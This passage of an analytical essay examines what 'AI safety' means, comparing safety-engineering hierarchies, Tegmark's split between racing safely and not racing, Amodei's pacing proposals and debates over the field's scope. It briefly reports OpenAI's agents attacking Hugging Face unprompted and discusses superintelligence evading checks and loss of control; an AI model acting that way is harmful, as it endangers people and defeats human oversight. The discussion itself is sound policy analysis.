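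A seatbelt belongs near the bottom of the hierarchy. The manufacturer installs it, as with an engineering control, but it only protects passengers who remember to fasten it. Not building superintelligence would be elimination, which is at the top. The CDC says elimination can be very hard to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest option while the process is still being designed. By that reasoning, the time to consider not building superintelligence is before anyone has built it.

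Alignment is harder to classify. If it worked completely, it would resemble substitution, because it would replace a superintelligence that might have harmful goals with one that does not. If it worked only partly, it would be one more imperfect barrier. Either way, it is meant to change the hazard itself, which a seatbelt does not do. Someone can therefore want to prevent catastrophe, not just make it less severe, and still want to build superintelligence.

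A critic could object that engineers usually eliminate a hazard *within* an activity and keep the activity itself. One of Leveson's examples is hospital tubing. Staff sometimes connect a tube for medicine to the wrong line, and the best solution is to make the tubes in different shapes so that the wrong ones cannot fit together. Training staff to be careful is second best, and spotting a wrong connection in time to reverse it is a last resort. With all three solutions, hospitals keep using tubes. But the halt that Soares wants is similar, because it would rule out only superintelligence and let chatbots and medical AI continue.

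Industry does not always follow the ranking. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, the chemist Trevor Kletz urged his industry to eliminate hazards wherever possible instead of just managing them. Ten years later, a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed 2,259 people by the official count. The plant used the chemical only as an intermediate, and another process would have made the same product without it. Yet in 2008 a plant in West Virginia still stored up to 90,000 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, nearly twice what had escaped at Bhopal. Its operators had considered safer alternatives and rejected them as too expensive. An AI company might likewise put elimination at the top of its safety manual and still reject it as too expensive.

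### Haddon's ten strategies

Road safety has its own version of the ranking. William Haddon, a physician who led the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, thought of injury as energy reaching the body in amounts it cannot withstand. Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, listed the points at which people can interrupt this process. As *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* summarises them, people can

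1. eliminate the hazard altogether,
2. reduce the amount of it,
3. prevent its release,
4. change the rate or distribution of its release,
5. separate it from people in space or time,
6. put a barrier in between,
7. change its basic qualities,
8. make people more resistant to damage,
9. counter the damage done, and
10. heal and rehabilitate the injured.

Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist at all. They suggest that manufacturers might not make all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns or dangerous toys, and they see no need to assume that the world will always have cigarettes. This is much the same idea as not building superintelligence, and it comes from injury prevention, a field that also studies seatbelts.

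Haddon also devised a table that sorts measures by whether they work before, during or after an accident. *A life course approach to injury prevention* applies it to car crashes, with good brakes and speed limits in the "pre-event" row and seatbelts in the "event" row. For extinction, the later measures, such as healing the injured, are useless because nobody would be left to carry them out. Anyone working on extinction therefore has to concentrate on the early part of Haddon's list.

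### Permission first

In some industries, a regulator's safety work includes refusing to allow a product until the company has shown that it is safe enough. Leveson notes that safety regulation usually involves approving a new system before anyone may use it. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs certification before its design can carry passengers. In the United States, a nuclear operator needs permission even to start building a plant.

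These rules are only a partial precedent for a ban on superintelligence. A refusal usually means "not yet" rather than "never". Regulators also ask for good evidence rather than proof, because no study can prove a substance harmless. Suppose a chemical raised people's lifetime chance of a fatal heart attack from 10% to 11%. It would kill one in every hundred people exposed, and even a large, careful study might well miss the effect.

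Most of the rules restrict use more than creation. A drug company may make and study a new compound in the laboratory long before it has permission to sell it. Yudkowsky and Soares think merely creating a superintelligence could be fatal, so the closest match to what they want is the permit required before building a nuclear plant.

A product must also be able to fail its safety test. David Manheim made this point about AI in a 2023 post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, using the example of a metal rod. An engineer can rate a rod for a certain load at a certain temperature, test it and reject it if it bends. Manheim argued that language models have no comparable specification. Testers check for many known kinds of failure, but nobody has settled what a model must never do or where people must not use it. He wrote that testing a model's safety is meaningless until somebody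 does. He considered any model unsafe if its developer released it without a relevant standard, a test against that standard and clear limits on its use.

Manheim's readers thought he had confused whether a thing is safe with whether people have a standard for judging its safety. One replied that a rod would be just as strong if nobody had ever written a standard for it, although putting it in a car would then be foolish. Another said that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe without an official standard for bears, and that almost everyone would need no further specification to call an AI unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe or unsafe whatever people know about it, but argued more narrowly that nobody can meaningfully call a system safe in some respect without an idea of what would make it unsafe in that respect.

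The narrower claim is hard to dispute, and it suggests a way to check what a company means by "safety". If the company's safety process can end only in a release, perhaps after some patching, the word does mean managing harm there. If the process can end in a decision not to build the next system, the word means something closer to what Leveson and Haddon had in mind.

### What everyone else hears

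Those who argue that "safety" implies managing harm can accept all of this and reply that the public and most executives have never read a safety manual and hear the word in its everyday sense. People who talk about road safety, ski safety or firearm safety usually assume that others will keep driving, skiing and owning guns. Even very ambitious programmes work this way. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in traffic, and yearly road deaths fell from 541 in that year to 221 in 2019. Sweden pursued the goal while still allowing people to drive, using roundabouts, central barriers and lower speed limits in towns.

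People use the adjective "safe" differently from the noun "safety". If skaters learn that the ice isn't safe, they go home. Some opponents of AGI use "safe" in this way. They argue that evolution-like pressures would eventually override whatever goals an AGI began with, so the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

The premise about ordinary talk is therefore mostly true of phrases that attach "safety" to an activity or product, as "AI safety" does, but false of the word "safe" and of safety engineering. A newcomer may well assume that people in AI safety want AI development to go ahead, but a safety engineer who recommends not building a superintelligence, and calls that safety, is using the word correctly.

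### Is catastrophe the expected result?

The premise about catastrophe is much more contentious. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight gives a common argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default: it is hard to predict what something vastly smarter than people would do, and people often treat less intelligent creatures badly.

Neither unpredictability nor the comparison with animals is enough to make catastrophe the expected result. Unpredictability is a reason to be very uncertain, which means some good outcomes remain possible. The comparison with animals shows how badly a powerful species can treat weaker ones without hating them, but chickens had no part in shaping human motives, whereas developers train their AI. To expect catastrophe, one also has to believe that developers cannot yet give a superintelligence goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky and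 Soares believe this, and much of their case depends on it.

The premise also covers only a superintelligence built with *present* methods, and methods may improve. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) finds some truth in the optimistic view that safety will improve as companies put more resources into it, partly because autonomous AI agents will have to be safe to be useful. But it warns that AI is advancing faster than markets and institutions adapt, so nobody can rely on them to make AI safe by default. Someone could accept this warning, agree that present methods would lead to disaster, and still expect better methods to arrive in time. The need for methods to keep up with capabilities would give that person a reason to do safety research, and perhaps to slow down, but not to conclude that people must never build superintelligence.

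Many of Soares's colleagues, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe between 25% and 40%. At those odds, catastrophe is less likely than not, but much more likely than a rare accident. Some early risk analysts proposed ignoring any danger that gave a person less than a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of death. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone would expose each person alive to 100,000 times that risk. Risk analysts have largely abandoned the limit, because whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return. Even so, the comparison suggests that the premise is stronger than it needs to be, since someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely may still have good reason to want elimination considered as an option.

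An expected result can also be an accident. In Leveson's slides, an accident is any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, however likely it was beforehand. She also separates safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is reliable anywhere, but firing it is safe in an empty desert and unsafe in a crowded shopping centre. She writes in *Safety-III* that most major accidents happen while a system is working with high reliability. A superintelligence that pursued the wrong goal flawlessly and killed everyone would fit this description. People who think that disaster is the default outcome can still call it an accident, and preventing it is still safety work.

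Leveson gives another reason not to be reassured by the lack of disasters so far. When nothing goes wrong for a long time, people tend to conclude that the risk has fallen, although it may be unchanged. They may then take less care and so increase the risk.

### Safe but useless

Soares has objected to the word "safety" for a different reason. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (October 2022), he worried that people would settle for a harmless but useless AI or refuse every risk. He preferred to say he worked on "alignment", though he feared that this word was losing its meaning too.

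His own definition sets a very low bar. Following Yudkowsky, he counts an AGI as "safe" if the chance that its deployment kills over a billion people is 50% or less. An AGI that barely met this definition would have an expected death toll of at least 500 million. By comparison, Cappelen and colleagues counted 10,000 deaths as a safety failure.

Soares was not proposing this level of risk as acceptable. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to any reasonable chance of survival. He compares the problem to a circuit that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority answer from 10,000 runs will be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, he thinks a team that could get the risk from a powerful AGI below 50% would probably have solved most of the alignment problem and could reduce the risk much further.

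The comparison is loose. Nobody could deploy a superintelligence 10,000 times and take a vote, and repetition would not remove a flaw common to every run. Soares's reasoning is most persuasive if a single unsolved problem causes most of the danger. If the remaining risk came from several separate sources, such as theft, misuse and a race between governments, reducing it from 50% to 1% might be as hard as getting it down to 50%. The threshold makes sense as a way to tell researchers where the hard part is, but it would not work as a public definition of "safe", because almost nobody would board a plane with those odds.

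The threshold also applies only to an AGI powerful enough to matter, since people can already build AI that will not destroy the world. Soares wanted an AGI able to carry out what he calls a "pivotal act", one that would end the period in which anyone's misaligned AGI might kill everyone. dynomight argues that harmlessness is not enough because building one safe AI does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. He recalls Bostrom's thought experiment in which people discover how to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Even if most people chose not to make one, that would be little protection against those who did.

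One commenter on *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, nullaogara, rejected the plan to have an AI enforce safety on everyone else. The commenter saw safety as a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring, alignment and care over deployment, rather than as a property of a single system that refrained from destroying the world. This view is closer to Leveson's description of the work, and it avoids giving one machine power over all the others. But it leaves open what to do about a developer who skips the layers.

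Soares's larger complaint was that safety is only a proxy for his actual goal, a future in which AI helps bring about something wonderful. He wrote that humanity should eventually build superintelligences, and said researchers should drop the label if it makes them forget this. Another reader suggested keeping both ideas, using "safe and beneficial AGI" for the larger project and "AGI safety" for the part about not killing everyone.

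The seatbelt complaint comes from critics who want a halt and fear that "safety" sounds as if development will go on regardless. Soares in 2022 feared almost the opposite, that the word sounded like a refusal ever to take a risk. The two concerns are compatible, and in the same post he endorsed researchers doing less to make AI more powerful, to give humanity time. But if the word sounds complacent to some people and timid to others, it cannot have a fixed implication that hides the option of not building.

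### Laptops and aeroplanes

Andrew Ng, who once compared long-term worries about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, thinks the word "safety" makes people too cautious. He wrote *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* in February 2025, the same week that the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Ng agrees with the critics that language shapes thought. But he believes the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, slowed AI development in Europe without making anyone safer, and he hopes that talking about "responsible AI" will bring AI's benefits sooner.

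His main objection is that the phrase treats a general technology as safe or unsafe in itself. Nobody worries about "laptop safety", he writes, because whether a laptop does harm depends on what people do with it. He thinks the same is true of AI, so people should stamp out harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes of real people, and leave the underlying technology alone. Two years earlier, a reader of Manheim's post had made the similar claim that there are no unsafe models, only "unsafe applications of that model". The reader made an exception for what they called exotic concerns about AI systems developing goals of their own.

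Ng grants that some machines are unsafe because of how their makers built them. People who work on existential risk are worried about this exception, so they can use it to answer him. An unsafe aeroplane, he says, has a large chance of mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. An AI that harmed people despite a careful, well-meaning user would be unsafe in the same way, and Amodei and colleagues described accidents of this kind in 2016. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, no user had asked them to. Whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane is a question of fact, and the aeroplane becomes the better comparison as AI does more on its own initiative.

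Ng is more convincing when he says that context matters, and safety engineers agree. After a workshop on safety design at MIT, Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concluded that "AI safety" treats a component as if it were a whole system. Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes his advice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." This is good advice for a hospital using a fallible model to read X-rays, since a doctor can check the results. It is less useful for a superintelligence that could evade such checks. Designing the whole system also includes deciding whether to include a component.

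The word "safety" obscures the option of not building a model, and Ng's vocabulary would obscure it more. If only applications can be unsafe, a government can have a safety reason to ban a deepfake app but never to stop a company from training a more powerful model.

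## One name for building carefully and for not building

Someone in AI safety may work for a company trying to build superintelligence, or for a campaign to ban it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks most people, including senior decision-makers, are unaware of the difference. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he divided the community into two camps.

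Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members usually argue that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B's position is "don't race to superintelligence", because its members expect the race to end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

According to Tegmark, the camps also tend to want different policies. Camp A prefers voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B prefers binding standards like the US rules for approving new medicines. Under such standards, he expects that companies would keep making powerful tools for science and medicine but could not build superintelligence until someone worked out how to meet the standards, which may be impossible.

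### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Tegmark illustrates the split with two short public statements. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

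The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed the 2023 statement. The 2025 list was much longer and more varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions the prince, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and a co-founder of Apple. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed both statements.

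| | 2023 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Stated purpose | Open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously | Show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence |
| Signatures | More than 350 at release | 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō |
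| Company heads | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) signed | Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US developers, and none signed |

Signing the 2023 sentence commits a person to a view of how serious the danger is, but not to any remedy. A company head and a campaigner can both sign it, even if one plans to reduce the risk by building carefully and the other by stopping the company. By contrast, anyone who signed the 2025 statement and kept racing would be breaking their word.

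A signature on the 2025 statement is therefore good evidence that someone belongs in Camp B, but a missing signature is poor evidence of belonging in Camp A. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. One reader of Tegmark's post, who had signed in 2023, accepted the condition about scientific consensus but rejected the one about public support, because smallpox vaccines and seatbelt laws had also been unpopular. (Another reader replied that humanity could have some say in the matter without holding a referendum.)

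Both camps can sincerely use the word "safely". Camp A uses it to describe how to build a superintelligence, while the 2025 statement uses it as part of the test for whether anyone may build one.

### Objections to the division

The commenter Raemon thought Tegmark had found a real distinction, but feared that naming the groups would harden them into factions, especially under a title that invites people to take sides. Another commenter also disliked polarisation, but was more worried about everyone they loved being killed. This commenter argued that if one plan would kill everybody and the other would not, people have to be able to say that the plans are different. That is a strong argument for distinguishing the plans, but a weaker one for sorting people, who can change their minds or support parts of both.

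Raemon also pointed out that Tegmark's description glosses over the difference between never building superintelligence and not building it until someone can do so safely. Other readers put both positions in Camp B, since both lead to the same recommendation for now. Their example was Stop AI and PauseAI, two campaign groups that disagree about what should follow a moratorium but, at least in PauseAI's view, are allies until there is one. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence one day might still oppose measures that would rule it out for good.

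Many people want both safety research and a halt. One commenter proposed a separate group for people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or align a superintelligence, and so want both efforts to have enough money. Another commenter called this group "fake" and guessed that almost nobody who claimed the position acted on it. But a third reader described doing something very similar, thinking about alignment because they expected attempts at a ban to fail, and supporting a ban as far as it had any chance. Wanting both is reasonable for the same reason that a passenger who cannot stop the driver should still wear a seatbelt.

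A commenter from OpenAI objected that the 2025 statement was too vague to become law, because nobody has agreed on what superintelligence is or what would count as developing it rather than AI in general. The commenter also expected a ban to drive the work into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. Tegmark answered that political will comes first and careful wording later. He gave the example of laws against child pornography, where experts settled who counts as a child only after most people agreed that there should be a ban.

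His comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Legislators could start from cases everyone recognised and argue about the borderline ones. With superintelligence, people also dispute the central case, because a training run that produces a better chatbot may also be a step towards a system nobody can control. The vagueness matters less if the statement is only meant to show what people think.

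Another reader said the signatories need not have wanted a law. In 1975 biologists agreed to a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA without waiting for legislation. But those biologists were mostly competing for scientific credit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which also discusses the moratorium, argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

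### What each side gains from a shared word

The commenter who defended the split welcomed the 2025 statement as a way to dissolve a "conflationary alliance". The term comes from Critch (2023), *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, and means an alliance that people form by using one word for different things. Critch interviewed people about consciousness and concluded that each used the word for whatever inner experience they valued. They could all agree that consciousness was morally valuable without realising how much their definitions differed.

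"AI safety" can have the same effect. An official and a donor may agree that AI safety deserves more money while one has better testing in mind and the other a ban. However, Critch was describing people who did not know how much they disagreed, and the leading figures in AI safety do know. For them, sharing the name is closer to being in an ordinary political coalition. The confusion is mostly among outsiders and newcomers, who may give money or years of work before learning that the name covers two different causes.

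Companies gain goodwill and staff from the shared name. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. Campaigners for a halt gain credibility, since a warning about extinction is hard to dismiss as eccentric when the companies building AI have signed it.

The shared name obscures the campaigners' demand, because a person who hears that the leading companies employ hundreds of people in "AI safety" may conclude that the problem is under control. It also hurts the companies, because their opponents can treat them as part of a movement to shut AI down. The newsletter Dossier, which is hostile to both camps, describes Amodei, Altman and the campaigners as a single "safety" movement seeking control of the industry. It also reports Vice-President Vance's suspicion that the big companies' requests for regulation are a "Trojan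 horse" to protect themselves from competitors, so campaigners who want to close a company's main project are accused of protecting its profits.

### Holly Elmore's case for a separation

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, runs PauseAI US. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a profile in her own words, the group wants an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, until there is representative oversight and developers can go further safely. She organised protests outside AI companies in San Francisco before moving to Washington, where she now lobbies politicians.

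In 2026 she told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she and the safety staff at Anthropic might seem to be talking about the same thing, "but I think no, we're not". She thinks they want to bring humanity safely into an era of very powerful AI but neglect the question of who will control it. She wants elected governments to decide. She would stop AI development first and perhaps restart it later, but only once it is safe.

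Elmore believes that governance has to come before technical work. She argues that an AI capable of great good could also do great harm, and that only governance can determine which it does. This seems too strong, since successful alignment would at least remove the danger of an AI causing harm that nobody intended. But an AI aligned with the leaders of one company could still endanger everyone else, and no technical method can settle whose goals it should serve. Elmore also complains that technical safety researchers either work for the AI companies or need their permission to study the models, leaving nobody able to hold the companies to account.

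Elmore's disagreement with other people in AI safety became concrete when the White House restricted Fable, an Anthropic model, in 2026. She thought the method was strange but was delighted to see a government stop a company. By her account, the technical safety community reacted badly. Even her host, Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, thought that Fable was probably doing more good than harm and that the danger lay in the later race to superintelligence.

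Elmore also criticises individuals by name. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout when he joined Anthropic. Earlier the same year, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore (2025) wrote that she felt betrayed by former allies who let themselves be "charmed and intimidated by the AI industry". Shapira objected that she was guessing at people's motives. She replied that the industry depends on people giving others the benefit of the doubt. She said that Yudkowsky, who also wants a treaty, was angry with her for calling out employees. People in Camp B therefore disagree about how to treat people in Camp A. Elmore still describes herself as belonging to a wing of "the AI safety movement", so she keeps the name but wants to exclude some people from it.

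### Safety-washing and real commitments

Safety-washing means using the language of safety to make risky or unrelated work look protective, as greenwashing does with the language of environmentalism. Elmore's best example is the pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026. She told Shapira that people were supposed to trust the company because of promises like this, which it then revised.

The pledge may still have been sincere, and it may have had some effect while it lasted. But its value depended on Anthropic keeping it when that became difficult, and people had given the company credit for that in advance. Anthropic then dropped it, citing competitors who would not stop, which was the situation where the pledge was most needed. The pledge had therefore made the company look more constrained than it was, whether or not anyone intended that.

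A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai accuses Anthropic of similarly shielding its military work from criticism. Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model authorised to run on classified US government networks, while the company stressed two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. This is a weaker example, because Anthropic later quarrelled with the Department of War, and a company that wanted only to look restrained could have given way quietly. Elmore, who took the government's side, read the dispute as Anthropic insisting on control of Claude even in military use.

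Safety research can make a race look respectable even if the researchers are honest and the research is good. One of Tegmark's readers thought the real disagreement among people who take the risk seriously was about this effect. Some think alignment research is worth doing anyway, while others think the effect does so much harm that people should work on stopping the race instead. Nobody has measured the effect, so both sides are relying on judgement. The argument about the climber and the chalk raises a similar worry.

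There is also evidence that a shared language can produce commitments. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called this "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but did not explicitly commit his company, xAI, to the arrangement.

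Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This works only if companies want a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think it is the right answer, which gives other companies a false impression of what recruits care about.

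The shared language was probably not the main cause of OpenAI's promise. The attack on Hugging Face had already shaken Altman and given him a reason to act. He said it led OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's promise also gave him something specific to copy.

People also disagree about what such a commitment is worth. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Earlier that year, Elmore had used almost the same example to explain regulatory capture, in which a regulator with an office in the bank makes friends there and comes to feel that he works for it. Either outcome is possible, depending largely on whether the evaluators can publish bad news without the company's consent and whether anyone has the power to act on it.

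### Does "pace" belong to either camp?

Tegmark's division faced a hard test in late 2026, when the head of a leading developer began to ask for a slowdown. The language of pacing had spread that summer through the open letter from AI company employees. Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some went further. Axios quoted Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comparing what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that "we must coordinate to slow down". Gao is a good example of Tegmark's warning that a person's employer does not reliably predict their camp.

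In September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He defined pacing as ensuring that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

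In November he proposed laws to go with it, including compulsory risk assessments and independent tests. The government could block a model's training as well as its release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and much more capable model to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the proposals and Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run. The company also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period.

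Amodei's aims still place him in Camp A. He wants to build very powerful AI, and one of his reasons for not stopping is to keep authoritarian states from building it first, the argument about China that Tegmark had listed. Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that his strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

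On policy, though, Amodei now wants much of the binding safety law that Tegmark associated with Camp B. His proposal still differs from the 2025 statement in how it handles uncertainty. The statement would keep superintelligence illegal until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to proceed. Amodei's proposal would let a company that had completed the required tests and waiting period continue unless the government found the risk unacceptable. Experts disagree so widely about superintelligence that this difference might decide whether anyone could build it.

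In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed much of the proposed law but thought it did far too little. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue during the delay. The 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

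He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, which sounds like Camp B. But if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both men's plans could move them towards the other camp as events unfold, and a label based on what they want today leaves that out.

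"Pace" does not belong to either camp, because it describes a speed and leaves the destination open. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given place. A 20-year ban would fit that definition, although Amodei's definition excludes a halt. As with "safety", people with very different plans can support the word, which is both an advantage and a drawback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns companies had tried were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A promise to slow down by a stated amount, checked by someone outside the company, would be much harder to misunderstand than "pace" or "safety".

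## Should one name cover both bias and extinction?

People disagree about which subjects, as well as which plans, belong to AI safety. A lending model that discriminates against black applicants is a safety problem on some definitions but not others. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quoted Yudkowsky as wanting "different names" for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI gives fair loans. Yudkowsky said that the two risks are different and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, also wanted more precise language. He said that people worried about deepfakes or open-source models should talk about those specifically.

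Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, agreed with them. He asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. No single agency could manage all of that. He also feared that public quarrels over ethnic diversity in AI-generated pictures would damage efforts to stop criminals from making bioweapons.

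His example is a good argument for dividing the work but a weaker one for using separate names. "Medicine" covers both brain surgery and skin rashes, and hospitals still assign them to different doctors. A broad name causes trouble mainly when someone has to act on the name alone, such as a donor giving to "AI safety" or an official choosing experts for a meeting about it.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Albergotti had the history backwards, saying that AI safety had always been broad and that other people were now trying to narrow it. In her view, it included the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and algorithmic surveillance of workers. By Albergotti's account, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias thought of themselves as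 working in a separate field. Both accounts are partly right, but neither settles what the name should cover now. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents of any size, but Critch remembers people using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction.

### Three definitions of the field

The most careful case for a broad name is *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini. They say terminology interests them only because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, which trends they take seriously and which experts politicians consult. They compare three ideas of where the boundaries of AI safety lie.

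| Name | What belongs to AI safety | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI | Using AI to create new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic Conception | Research exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future AI | Reducing bias in a system that is already in use |
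| Engineering Conception | Research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception. They expect that many researchers would agree with it if asked, but think these researchers often apply a narrower idea in practice. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Another is an introduction to "AGI safety" by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo bases the whole subject on the danger of machines that are much more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with human goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read him as describing AI safety itself under another name, not a specialised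 branch of it.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes some moral questions about AI. Whether anyone has the right to let an algorithm make parole decisions, for example, is a question about legitimate power, and it would remain even if the algorithm harmed nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude research on justice for people AI has already harmed, unless that research helps prevent further harm. They describe safety research as usually assuming that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, so scholars who dispute whether fairness can be measured are often not doing safety research.

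AI ethics would not fit inside AI safety even under the Safety Conception, which excludes more than it may seem to. Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Much of that is hard to quantify as harm, so a study on reducing errors in facial recognition would qualify as safety research more easily than one on whether the police should use it at all.

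### Choosing the best concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception through conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have, not only which one people have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they redefined "planet" and left Pluto out. The philosopher Herman Cappelen, one of the three who described the climber and the chalk, calls the method "assessing and improving our representational devices". Feminist philosophers have developed a practical version for concepts such as gender, in which they decide what purposes a concept should serve and then revise it to serve them.

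Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose two purposes for the concept of AI safety and use them as tests. The concept should explain why the field's most typical research belongs together, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes. They say a definition affects harm indirectly, by influencing how people rank research projects and whose advice governments hear.

The first test requires something that connects philosophical work on whether machines would seek power with technical work on spotting abnormal inputs. The Safety Conception provides this connection because both kinds of work aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception does worse because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A method for seeing what happens inside a model, or for training it on people's preferences, has no special connection to catastrophe. Some small and large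 harms also have the same cause. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because it learned from text containing both.

The Engineering Conception fails for a different reason, which is that it would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license AI models by the computing power used to train them, since neither uses engineering methods. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm from AI, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not see what could unite such a collection.

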